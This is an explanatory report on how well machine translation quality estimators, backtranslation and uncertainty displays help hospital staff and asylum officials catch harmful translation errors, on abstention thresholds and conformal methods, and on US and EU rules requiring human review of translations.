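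Estimators are weakest in the languages where machine translation most needs checking. When compared with nearly 13,000 human ratings of translations involving African languages, most estimators' scores had a correlation below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was around 0.1.

The main change in 2026 is that smaller models have caught up. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' overview of that year's evaluation as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, likewise found that open models with under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) ranked translation systems better than older trained estimators did. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers and keep patients' records private. But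 matching other estimators is of limited use if they miss most errors.

Detecting only errors that change the meaning may be easier. *How Small Can You Go?* tested models with under two billion parameters on this task for English-to-German translation. After further training, a one-billion-parameter model best balanced speed and accuracy, and its decisions correlated at 0.77 with the correct labels on an artificial test set. The smallest models more often missed wrong names and numbers, which are among the worst errors to miss in a prescription.

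### Whether fluency sways the estimators

The table includes Sentinel-cand to test this. Sentinel-cand receives only the translation, so it cannot judge adequacy, yet it ranked translations slightly better than COMETKiwi, which also receives the source. COMETKiwi may still use the source. Sentinel-cand could do this well without it because inaccurate translations are often clumsy too, and annotators marked awkward wording as well as wrong meaning. An estimator can evidently get an average result on this benchmark by judging the translation alone, so a good result is weak evidence that an estimator would catch a misleading translation.

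FACET's rankings raise a similar doubt about language model judges. It gave post-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, and translations people wrote from scratch an average of 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may rank translations higher for being polished or for staying close to the structure of the source. They had no human ratings to help them decide between these explanations.

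Estimators can also score text higher just because it is typical. One of the 2025 test sets, GAMBIT+, pairs masculine and feminine translations of sentences about people's jobs where the source does not specify gender. Both versions are correct, but every estimator analysed scored them differently on average. UvA-MT had one of the widest gaps, as one might expect of a score based on token probabilities. Most estimators scored the masculine version higher overall, though often not for nurses and cleaners.

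The most direct test of fluency is CoDrift, a set of 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. A discharge sheet that gets the diagnosis right and then continues with invented advice would follow the same pattern.

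## What happens when users are shown signs of doubt

An estimator that misses many errors could still help if its warnings led people to recheck the right sentences. Several research teams have tested this by showing people a sign of doubt, such as a backtranslation, a quality label or highlighted words, and recording what they did next.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

A sign of doubt can help people catch bad translations in two ways. It may help them tell bad translations from good ones, or it may simply make them more suspicious, so that they reject more translations of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates these effects. It counts a hit when someone rejects a bad translation and a false alarm when she rejects a good one:

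d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a clerk rejects 50% of bad translations and 16% of good ones. Her d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1. A more suspicious colleague rejects 84% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones, so his d′ is 1 − 0 = 1. He catches far more bad translations but is no better at telling them from good ones. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Under the theory's standard assumptions, if either clerk were shown one good and one bad translation, they would pick out the bad one 76% of the time.

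Making users more suspicious of translations can still be worthwhile when a missed error could injure someone. But a hospital can do that without any software, by telling staff to call an interpreter more often. If staff can better tell wrong translations from correct ones, the hospital can catch more errors with the same number of interpreters.

### More confidence, but no better translations

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) studied people writing in a language they did not know. The 52 English-speaking participants typed English text based on prompts, such as a filled-in form, and saw a Czech or Estonian translation. They could reword the English until they were satisfied. Some screens also showed a backtranslation, marks on words that were probably wrong, suggested paraphrases, or a combination of these. Participants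 rated their confidence in each final translation from 1 to 5, and 15 native speakers of Czech or Estonian rated its quality on the same scale.

Across 2,486 completed tasks, backtranslation raised average confidence by 0.6 points but made no significant difference to overall quality. Confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14). Average confidence was 2.84 among people who saw only the word marks and 4.15 among those who saw only a backtranslation, although native speakers rated the two sets of translations almost equally (4.13 and 4.24).

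Speed may also have affected confidence. One Czech system was a fast, simplified copy of a more accurate one. Participants were about as confident in the copy (3.73) as in the original (3.70), although its translations scored lower for quality (4.19 against 4.33).

The participants' earlier drafts suggest why rewording achieved so little. Some people had tried a complete version of their text before settling on another. With backtranslation as the only aid, the final translation matched the English 0.33 points better than the earlier one had, but the English had moved 0.24 points further from what the prompt asked for, which cancelled most of the gain. Similarly, a doctor who simplifies "Take one with food, unless you feel sick" until the backtranslation looks right may end up with an accurate translation of an incomplete instruction.

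The extra confidence may have been justified, because most of the translations were good. The experiment cannot show whether backtranslation helped people tell good translations from bad ones, since nobody had to accept or reject a translation. People also wrote everyday messages, with little at stake.

### Physicians with labels or backtranslations

Mehandru and colleagues gave 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, then rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. They then repeated the task on the same sentences with an aid. Thirty saw one of three COMET-QE quality labels for each sentence, and the other 35 saw a backtranslation, also by Google Translate.

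The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. For S sentences,

CWA = (1/S) Σₛ ±(cₛ/5)

where cₛ is the confidence rating for a sentence, and the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A physician who makes three right decisions with confidence 5, 4 and 2 and a wrong one with confidence 5 scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 1)/4 = 0.30. If she had rated the wrong decision 1, she would have scored 0.50.

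Quality labels significantly raised average CWA, from 11.2 to 19.6. With backtranslation, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not significant. The formula gives values only between −1 and 1, and Mehandru and colleagues do not explain the scale of their averages, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

CWA also has a weakness as a measure of appropriate reliance, because anyone who is right more than half the time can raise their score just by being more confident in every decision. A physician who is right on 75% of sentences and always rates her confidence as 3 out of 5 scores (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.6 = 0.30. If she makes the same decisions with a confidence of 5, she scores 0.50. Some of the labels' benefit may therefore have come from reassuring physicians rather than improving their decisions. Mehandru and colleagues report the groups' overall results only as CWA,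 with no separate figure for correct decisions.

The results for individual sentences favour backtranslation. Every translation in this table was inadequate, so rejecting it was the right decision.

| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk | Rejected by physicians with backtranslation | Rejected by physicians with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines for seizures | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
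| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Knee drained by surgeons | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

For the six riskier sentences, the average hit rate was 87% with backtranslation and 46% with labels. These rates cannot show which aid improved physicians' ability to tell good translations from bad ones, because the published results do not include false alarm rates, the shares of good translations that physicians rejected. If physicians with labels rejected 10% of good translations, their d′, a measure of this ability, would be 1.18. Physicians with backtranslations would have a higher d′ only if they rejected less than about 48% of good translations.

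The doctors who saw backtranslations may well have been more suspicious in general, since they had the higher CWA on inadequate translations while the label group had the higher CWA on adequate ones. Backtranslation adds errors of its own, which could have led cautious doctors to reject correct translations. Even so, a hospital might reasonably prefer unnecessary calls to an interpreter over a wrong antibiotic dose.

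The labels gave physicians only limited help. Bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the 28 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Rejecting every translation without the best label would have caught nine of the 13 inadequate ones and wrongly rejected five of the 15 adequate ones (d′ = 0.93). Rejecting only those with the worst label would have caught three inadequate translations and wrongly rejected one adequate one (d′ = 0.76). Two risky translations had received the best label, so a physician who trusted it had no reason to reject them.

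Average confidence in using the tools at work was low, at 2.6 out of 5 for the quality labels and 1.6 for Google Translate among those who had seen backtranslations. The sentences were error-prone, so backtranslation showed these physicians many faults, whereas most participants in the 2021 experiment saw good translations. That could explain why backtranslation reassured the 2021 participants but not the physicians. The physicians were also told to ignore legal risk and to assume that an interpreter had already explained everything to the patient, so they may have accepted more translations than they would on a ward.

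### Four aids for people who knew no Spanish

Ki and colleagues compared four aids in *Should I Share this Translation?* They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Participants read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Ten of the translations were safe. After each decision, participants saw one of the four aids and decided again.

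The first group saw xCOMET's error highlights on the Spanish text. The second read the open language model Llama 3's short assessment of the translation. The third saw a backtranslation, and the fourth saw AskQE's questions and answers in a table that used colour to show whether the answers matched.

| Aid | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
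| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The improvement was significant for every aid except highlights. Final accuracy was significantly higher with question-answer tables than with highlights or explanations, but not significantly higher than with backtranslation.

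Ki and colleagues are measuring reliance on the aid, so they call changing from a right decision to a wrong one "over-reliance" and staying with a wrong decision "under-reliance". Separating decisions on good translations from those on bad ones makes it easier to see over-reliance on the translation itself, meaning acceptance of a bad translation. The next table does this using the published counts, which give percentages that differ from the paper's by up to two points.

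| Aid | Bad translations rejected, before and after | Good translations rejected, before and after | d′, before and after | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 47%, 54% | 27%, 25% | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Model's explanation | 53%, 68% | 27%, 31% | 0.68, 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Backtranslation | 51%, 62% | 31%, 19% | 0.52, 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Question-answer table | 54%, 69% | 22%, 15% | 0.86, 1.53 | 0.67 |

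Backtranslation improved discrimination as much as question-answer tables did. The group with the tables finished with the highest accuracy partly because it was already the most accurate before seeing any aid. That initial difference was probably due to chance, since Ki and colleagues assigned the aids at random. A hospital that already has backtranslation may therefore gain less from switching to question-answer tables than the final scores suggest.

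The backtranslation group is the clearest example of users getting better at telling good translations from bad ones. Its members rejected 146 of 360 translations both before and after they saw the aid, but the number of bad translations among those rejected rose from 91 to 112, while the number of good ones fell from 55 to 34.

Explanations worked more like a general warning. Rejections in that group rose from 144 to 179, including 28 more bad translations and seven more good ones. The group ended up rejecting almost as large a share of the bad translations as people shown question-answer tables, but it rejected twice as many good ones. People still rated explanations as helpful as question-answer tables, at 4.39 out of 5, and only slightly less worth using again. The model that wrote the explanations dates from 2024, and a newer one would probably give fewer misleading assessments.

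Highlights helped least for people who could not read the highlighted words. One participant thought only someone who already knew Spanish could use them. Backtranslations and question-answer tables put both sides of the comparison in English, so people could use what they knew about the sentence's intended meaning.

Even with the best aid, people accepted 31% of the bad translations, and with highlights they accepted 46%. Eighteen people per group is too few to measure the gains in d′ precisely. The study also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without an aid, so reconsidering alone might explain part of every gain, and possibly all of the small gain with highlights.

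The choice of errors probably made backtranslation look better than it would in practice. The researchers created the errors by altering good human translations, for example by changing or leaving out a detail. Google Translate had not made these mistakes, so it was not especially likely to hide them when it translated the text back. A system translating its own output back might restore the expected English, as in the example in which "once" meant eleven.

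### Highlights for professional translators

Error highlights might help readers more if they know both languages. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators who post-edited biomedical abstracts and social media posts machine-translated from English into Italian or Dutch. The study involved 42 translators, 24 of whom did the main post-editing task.

Some translators saw no highlights. Others saw highlights from xCOMET, highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, or highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had already changed. The last kind represented the best that software might achieve. Only three translators in each language worked with each kind of highlight.

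The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than translators without. Most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that they were mistaken, but with only 13 errors and so few translators, the difference could easily be due to chance.

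Highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, while other kinds of highlights missed some. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors after the model had finished translating. The model therefore had to assign probabilities to words it had not chosen, and it might have shown less uncertainty about its own mistakes.

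Highlights also changed how much people edited. Italian translators who saw them changed 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those who did not. Dutch translators changed less with highlights (9% to 11%) than without (14%), but concentrated their changes on the highlighted words. The highlights seem to have made the Italian translators more suspicious of the text and shifted the Dutch translators' attention. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may matter, but the groups were so small that individual habits could also explain the difference.

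A translator who checked only the words xCOMET highlighted would miss most of the changes that translators made when working without highlights. xCOMET highlighted 12% of the text in each language, which covered 35% of what those translators changed in Italian and 24% in Dutch. Some of the professionals noticed such gaps and went back to checking every sentence. This helped them catch problems that weren't highlighted, but it also removed most of the reason for having highlights.

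Highlights also didn't reliably save time. Two-thirds of the translators who had them worked more slowly on the biomedical texts, some taking up to twice as long, while the same proportion worked faster on social media posts. This may be because checking a highlighted medical term takes longer than fixing an awkward phrase.

### Doubt in a model's own answers

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the phrase in the title, one of the simplest signs of doubt a generated answer can include. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), that phrase made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

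A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the chatbot reserves it for doubtful answers. If it came before every answer, people might reject more right answers as well as wrong ones, or learn to ignore it. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's real uncertainty helped people recognise doubtful answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to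 accept an answer.

Here a hit means rejecting a wrong answer, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 17.3% | 0.90 | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% | 0.60 | 61.7% |
| Figure for each step | 48.1% | 18.0% | 0.87 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 42.7% | 11.4% | 1.02 | 64.8% |

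No display significantly improved accuracy, and the differences in d′ are too uncertain to rank the displays. The effects on behaviour were clearer. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no signs of uncertainty (73.0% against 67.4%), and they accepted more of both its right and wrong answers. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as approved, since a long answer with only a few words shaded red may look more thoroughly checked than a plain one.

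The diagram of reasoning steps also led people to check less, even though it lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. People can treat a sign of doubt as a substitute for the checking it was meant to prompt. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had already summarised the key information.

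Better uncertainty estimates might have produced better results. The model often assigned high confidence to wrong answers, so the displays gave people poor information about which answers to question. Each display also calculated uncertainty differently, so the experiment compared whole designs, not just levels of detail.

Citations can mislead people too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a 2026 study of real conversations with chatbots, reports from earlier experiments that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the cited source gives weak support.

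### The aids compared

The table shows the effects of each aid. A gain in d′ means users were better at telling good output from bad, and "unknown" means the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

| Experiment | Users | Aid | Measured effect | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and colleagues | Senders who could not read the translation | Backtranslation | Confidence up 0.6 points, no significant change in quality | Unknown |
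| Mehandru and colleagues | Physicians who could not read the translation | Quality labels | CWA from 11.2 to 19.6 | Unknown |
| Mehandru and colleagues | Physicians who could not read the translation | Backtranslation | CWA not significantly changed, but more dangerous errors caught than with labels | Unknown |
| Ki and colleagues | Senders who could not read the translation | Error highlights | Accuracy from 59.3% to 64.7%, not significant | +0.23 |
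| Ki and colleagues | Senders who could not read the translation | Model's explanation | Accuracy from 63.4% to 69.3% | +0.29 |
| Ki and colleagues | Senders who could not read the translation | Backtranslation | Accuracy from 60.3% to 71.6% | +0.67 |
| Ki and colleagues | Senders who could not read the translation | Question-answer table | Accuracy from 65.9% to 76.5% | +0.67 |
| Sarti and colleagues | Translators who knew both languages | Error highlights | 16% to 20% more planted errors corrected | Unknown |
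| Kim, Liao and colleagues | Readers of generated answers | "I'm not sure, but" | Less reliance on wrong answers | Unknown |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Readers of generated answers | Bar for the whole answer | No significant change in accuracy | −0.30 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Readers of generated answers | Figure for each step | No significant change in accuracy, less outside checking | −0.03 |
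| Villavicencio and colleagues | Readers of generated answers | Shaded words | No significant change in accuracy, more agreement with the model | +0.12 |

The largest gains came from aids that gave people something to compare with what they already understood. With labels, highlights and explanations, people have to trust a second piece of software, which may have missed the same error. But Ki's is the only translation experiment in the table for which d′ can be calculated, so the evidence that comparison works better comes from only 20 sentences and one language pair.

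### What would help the recipient

Only senders used backtranslation in these experiments, and they could compare it with the English original. Recipients usually have no original they can read.

Ki and colleagues say that backtranslation would not suit people who read only the target language. They suggest that explanations would have to appear in the reader's language and that question-answer tables would need a different design. Highlights could stay as they are, and might work better for recipients than for the English speakers in the experiment. An asylum official who sees a highlighted "we" in an English statement can read the word and ask an interpreter about it. Highlights would still tend to miss omissions.

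Backtranslation could still help in an asylum case if the official gave it to the applicant, who knows what the statement should say. The Afghan woman whose "I" became "we" may not have been able to check the English statement, but she could have read or listened to a translation of it back into Pashto. If the software had kept the plural, she might have noticed that her story now included people who had not been there. This check would miss any error that the return translation happened to correct, and some applicants might hesitate to correct an official document. None of these experiments tested this approach.

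## When to withhold output or require a human

If an organisation cannot count on its staff to act on warnings, its software can withhold a translation, or send it to a human translator, when the risk of error is too high. Researchers call this abstention. Some abstention rules use an estimate of the risk in each text. Others, mostly written by lawmakers and courts, cover whole categories of text, however good a particular translation seems.

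### Coverage and the error rate

Coverage is the share of outputs that the software releases. The other figure that matters is the error rate among those released outputs:

coverage = outputs released / all outputs

error rate = wrong outputs released / outputs released

In an invented example, a hospital machine-translates 1,000 instructions, and 50 of the translations contain a harmful error. Quality estimation software ranks the translations from most to least trustworthy, and the hospital decides how far down the list to accept them.

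| Instructions released | Coverage | Harmful errors released | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 800 | 80% | 24 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% |

Lower coverage reduces the error rate only because this software ranks the instructions fairly well by how likely they are to be wrong. If the hospital withheld instructions at random, the error rate would stay at about 5% at every level of coverage.

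Real estimators can do much worse than this one. Mehandru and colleagues tested quality labels for translations. Releasing only the translations with the best label would have meant withholding half of the full set, and 29% of those released would still have been inadequate, compared with 46% of the full set.

### When review is worth its cost

If human review costs 1 unit and reliably fixes a harmful error that would cost 50, it is worthwhile when

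p × 50 > 1, or p > 1/50 = 2%

where p is the chance that the text contains such an error. Applied to the hospital's 1,000 instructions, these costs give the following totals.

| Instructions released | Cost of reviewing the rest | Cost of errors released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 800 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| 200 | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

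Releasing 500 instructions costs the least of these options, although releasing 200 gives a lower error rate. The 300 extra instructions that the stricter rule sends to review contain only four errors, or 1.3%, which is below the 2% threshold.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, review is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1/(0.6 × 50) = 3.3%. A dosing error might be far more harmful than the assumed value of 50. At 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, even if reviewers catch every error. To be 95% confident that the true rate was that low, a hospital would have to check about 15,000 translations and find no harmful errors. Few hospitals could do this for even one language, which is a good argument for sending all dosing instructions to a human, whatever the software's estimate.

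### When the estimated risk is wrong

The 2% rule assumes well-calibrated estimates. If the software gives a batch of translations a 1% chance of harmful error and the true rate is 4%, the hospital releases them at an average cost of 2 units each, when review would have cost 1. If the software estimates 4% and the true rate is 1%, the hospital reviews each translation at a cost of 1 unit to save an average of half a unit. An estimate of 20% when the true rate is 40% does no harm, because both figures lead to review.

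A hospital can correct a consistent bias in the estimates by having translators check a sample and then adjusting the threshold. It is harder to notice estimates that are right on average but wrong for one language. Suppose the software gives 2,000 translations a 1.5% chance of harmful error, and 30 of them contain one, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated overall. But 1,800 are in Spanish, with nine errors, and 200 are in Somali, with 21. The rule releases all of them. This is sensible for the Spanish translations, since the loss from errors is 450 units and the loss from review would have been 1,800. For the Somali ones, the loss from errors is 1,050 units and the loss from review would have been only 200.

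### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set a threshold that limits how often errors get through, even if the software's scores are not calibrated probabilities. One version works as follows:

1. Bilingual reviewers collect n translations that they have judged to be bad.
2. The software gives each one a suspicion score, with higher scores for translations it rates as less trustworthy.
3. The hospital chooses the share of bad translations it will tolerate missing, α, and calculates k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
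4. It sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score and withholds every new translation that scores at least that high.

With 99 bad translations and α = 10%, k is 10. A new bad translation of the same kind, ranked with these 99, is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It is missed only if it ranks among the ten lowest, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%.

This guarantee limits the share of bad translations that the rule misses. It does not directly limit the error rate among released translations, and it does not limit how many good translations the rule withholds. The next table shows the results of applying the rule to 1,000 translations, 50 of them bad, with three hypothetical estimators.

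| Estimator | Good translations withheld | Coverage | Bad translations released | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 90% | 10% | 5 | 5.0% |
| Weak | 60% | 38.5% | 5 | 1.3% |
| Strong | 20% | 76.5% | 5 | 0.7% |

All three meet the guarantee. The random scores meet it by withholding nearly everything, and the few translations that are released are no safer than the original batch. A supplier that advertises a conformal guarantee should therefore also report coverage.

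The proof holds only if the new translations resemble the calibration set, so that any ordering of old and new is equally likely. A hospital loses that assurance if it calibrates the rule on clumsy errors in Spanish and then uses it for Somali, or updates its translation software. If the new system's errors are more fluent, they may get lower suspicion scores and pass, while the software would still display the same 10% figure.

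Even without any such change, the 10% is an average across languages. Suppose that of every 100 bad translations, 80 are in Spanish and 20 are in Somali, and the rule misses four of the Spanish ones and six of the Somali ones. The overall miss rate is 10%, but the Somali rate is 30%. In their 2024 paper *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva and Martins put conformal ranges around quality scores and found similar gaps between language pairs. They evened out the ranges' coverage by calibrating each group separately. Using separate calibration to decide which translations to withhold requires enough examples in each language. To limit misses in Somali to 1%, a hospital would need at least 99 bad Somali translations identified by bilingual reviewers.

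### Why language models guess

Language models can also decline to answer, but the usual tests give developers little reason to encourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common scoring methods reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Of ten widely used tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

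They proposed that tests should state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 98%, a wrong answer loses 49 points. This matches the hospital's rule exactly. Compared with sending a translation for review, releasing a correct one saves 1 unit, and releasing one with a harmful error loses 49.

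OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly better on correct answers alone, but if each error took off a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so declining more often had not made its answers safe to accept unchecked.

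Scoring may not be the only reason models fail to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models for *AbstentionBench* in 2025, using questions that often had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to test abstention separately rather than assume it improves with general ability.

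A translation is also less suited than a trivia answer to being released or withheld as a whole. If one line of a discharge sheet is doubtful, the software could replace that line with "ask the pharmacist about this line" and release the rest, so the patient would know that something was missing.

### Abstention in translation systems

Translation researchers have mostly used abstention to reduce computation. In *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025), a small model translates everything, and quality estimation flags the weaker translations for a larger model to redo. The combination matched the larger model's quality while using it for 30% to 50% of the texts. A hospital could send the flagged texts to a human translator instead. But the result is for average quality, and a good average can hide a serious error.

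*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system that follows fixed rules for retrying a failed translation or switching to another model. The paper identifies a system that learns when to accept, retry or abstain as an obvious comparison, but does not test one. It also cites HiL-Bench, which tests whether AI agents ask for missing information or silently guess.

For some ambiguous sentences, translation software would do better to ask the user a question than to withhold its output. The Spanish sentence "Llegó con su hija" does not specify whether a man or a woman arrived with the daughter, so the software could ask. A patient who typed the sentence could answer immediately, which would be much faster than waiting for an interpreter. An asylum official translating someone else's statement could not answer, and would still need the applicant or an interpreter.

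### What people do after the software declines

Abstention helps only if someone then makes a better decision than the software would have. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022) by asking people to classify wildlife-camera photographs that their software was unsure about. People were most accurate when they knew the software had declined to decide but did not see its prediction. A reviewer might likewise be more accurate if she translated a doubtful sentence before seeing the machine's version, although she would lose the time that post-editing saves.

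That experiment used photographs of animals and required participants to give an answer, so its results may not apply to a busy ward. A nurse whose approved software refuses to translate a dosing instruction might call an interpreter, but she might also paste the instruction into a free app on her phone. Using the app is worse than releasing the approved software's translation with a warning, because the hospital then has no record of what the patient read. The risk is realistic, since some Home Office staff already use unapproved AI tools in asylum work. Hospitals could measure it by comparing the number of refusals with the number of interpreter calls that follow.

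### The American rule for medical translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive US federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to services, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Slator's *New Proposed Rule to Section 1557 May Expand Language Access* quotes nearly identical wording from the earlier proposal.

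Any one of these conditions is enough to trigger the rule, so it covers almost every discharge instruction and consent form. A hospital could still use unreviewed machine translation for a parking notice. The rule applies to written translation, and separate provisions cover interpreters for conversations.

A category rule of this kind requires review even when a translation reads perfectly and the software reports high confidence, so fluency cannot mislead anyone into skipping it. But the rule treats all languages alike, although machine translation is far more reliable in some than in others, and it does not adjust as systems improve. Much of its evidence was already old when HHS proposed it. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, the proposal cited a 2013 paper and a review of studies from 2006 to 2016, along with a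 2021 study that reported large gains from neural systems. Later hospital studies support the requirement strongly for Somali and Armenian but less clearly for Spanish.

The review requirement was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The court did not strike down the section on language assistance, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule's remaining provisions are still in force.

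Enforcement is less certain. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes. An explainer updated in December 2025 by the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, said that the regulations under both Title VI and Section 1557 covered unintentional as well as intentional discrimination against people with limited English. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that HHS has since removed disparate impact, where a policy puts one group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it, from its Title VI rules. A hospital that gives every non-English speaker unchecked machine translation is more likely to be trying to save money than to discriminate, so a complaint under Title VI would now be harder to win. The duty to review translations is in the separate Section 1557 rule,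 but it protects patients only if HHS investigates hospitals that ignore it.

### Federal agencies and English-only services

US federal policy has moved away from translation generally while encouraging machine translation. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 directing agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In July the Justice Department's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", but did not define responsible use or require a human to check the output.

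The memo says that agencies should accurately translate any information critical to their mission and add a note that the English version is authoritative. The note correctly states the translation's legal status, but a reader who needs a translation cannot check it against the English. If the software changes a deadline of 3 June to 3 July, the note gives the agency a reason to enforce the June date against someone who relied on the translation.

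The July memo let agency heads continue multilingual services that their work required. The Justice Department issued new guidance on 12 November 2026. Its central instruction is that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English" (Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The department is taking comments until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026), so the text may still change.

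A Somali-speaking mother may have a right to human review of a translated document from a hospital, but not of a translated letter from a federal benefits office. The right depends on which law governs each organisation, and has little to do with how much harm an error in either text could cause.

### Europe's AI Act and rules of evidence

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by use. Its high-risk list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications or assess the reliability of evidence in them, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

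These requirements may not apply to translation software. The Act exempts a listed system that performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, and its preamble gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of such a task. The rationale is that these tasks have very little influence on the later assessment, but the Afghan woman's statement, in which "I" became "we", is a clear counterexample. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, so a regulator could at least challenge them. The Act does not bind the Home Office, because Britain has left the EU.

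American immigration rules require anyone who submits a foreign-language document to the immigration service to include a full English translation, with a translator's signed statement that it is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate. Someone who cannot read Pashto could not honestly sign that statement for a Pashto document, however good the English looked. The rule is useful because it requires someone who can judge whether the English matches the original. But officials who cannot read Pashto have no easy way to tell a careful translator's signature from that of a friend who skimmed the machine output, and applicants who cannot afford a translator may have no one else to ask.

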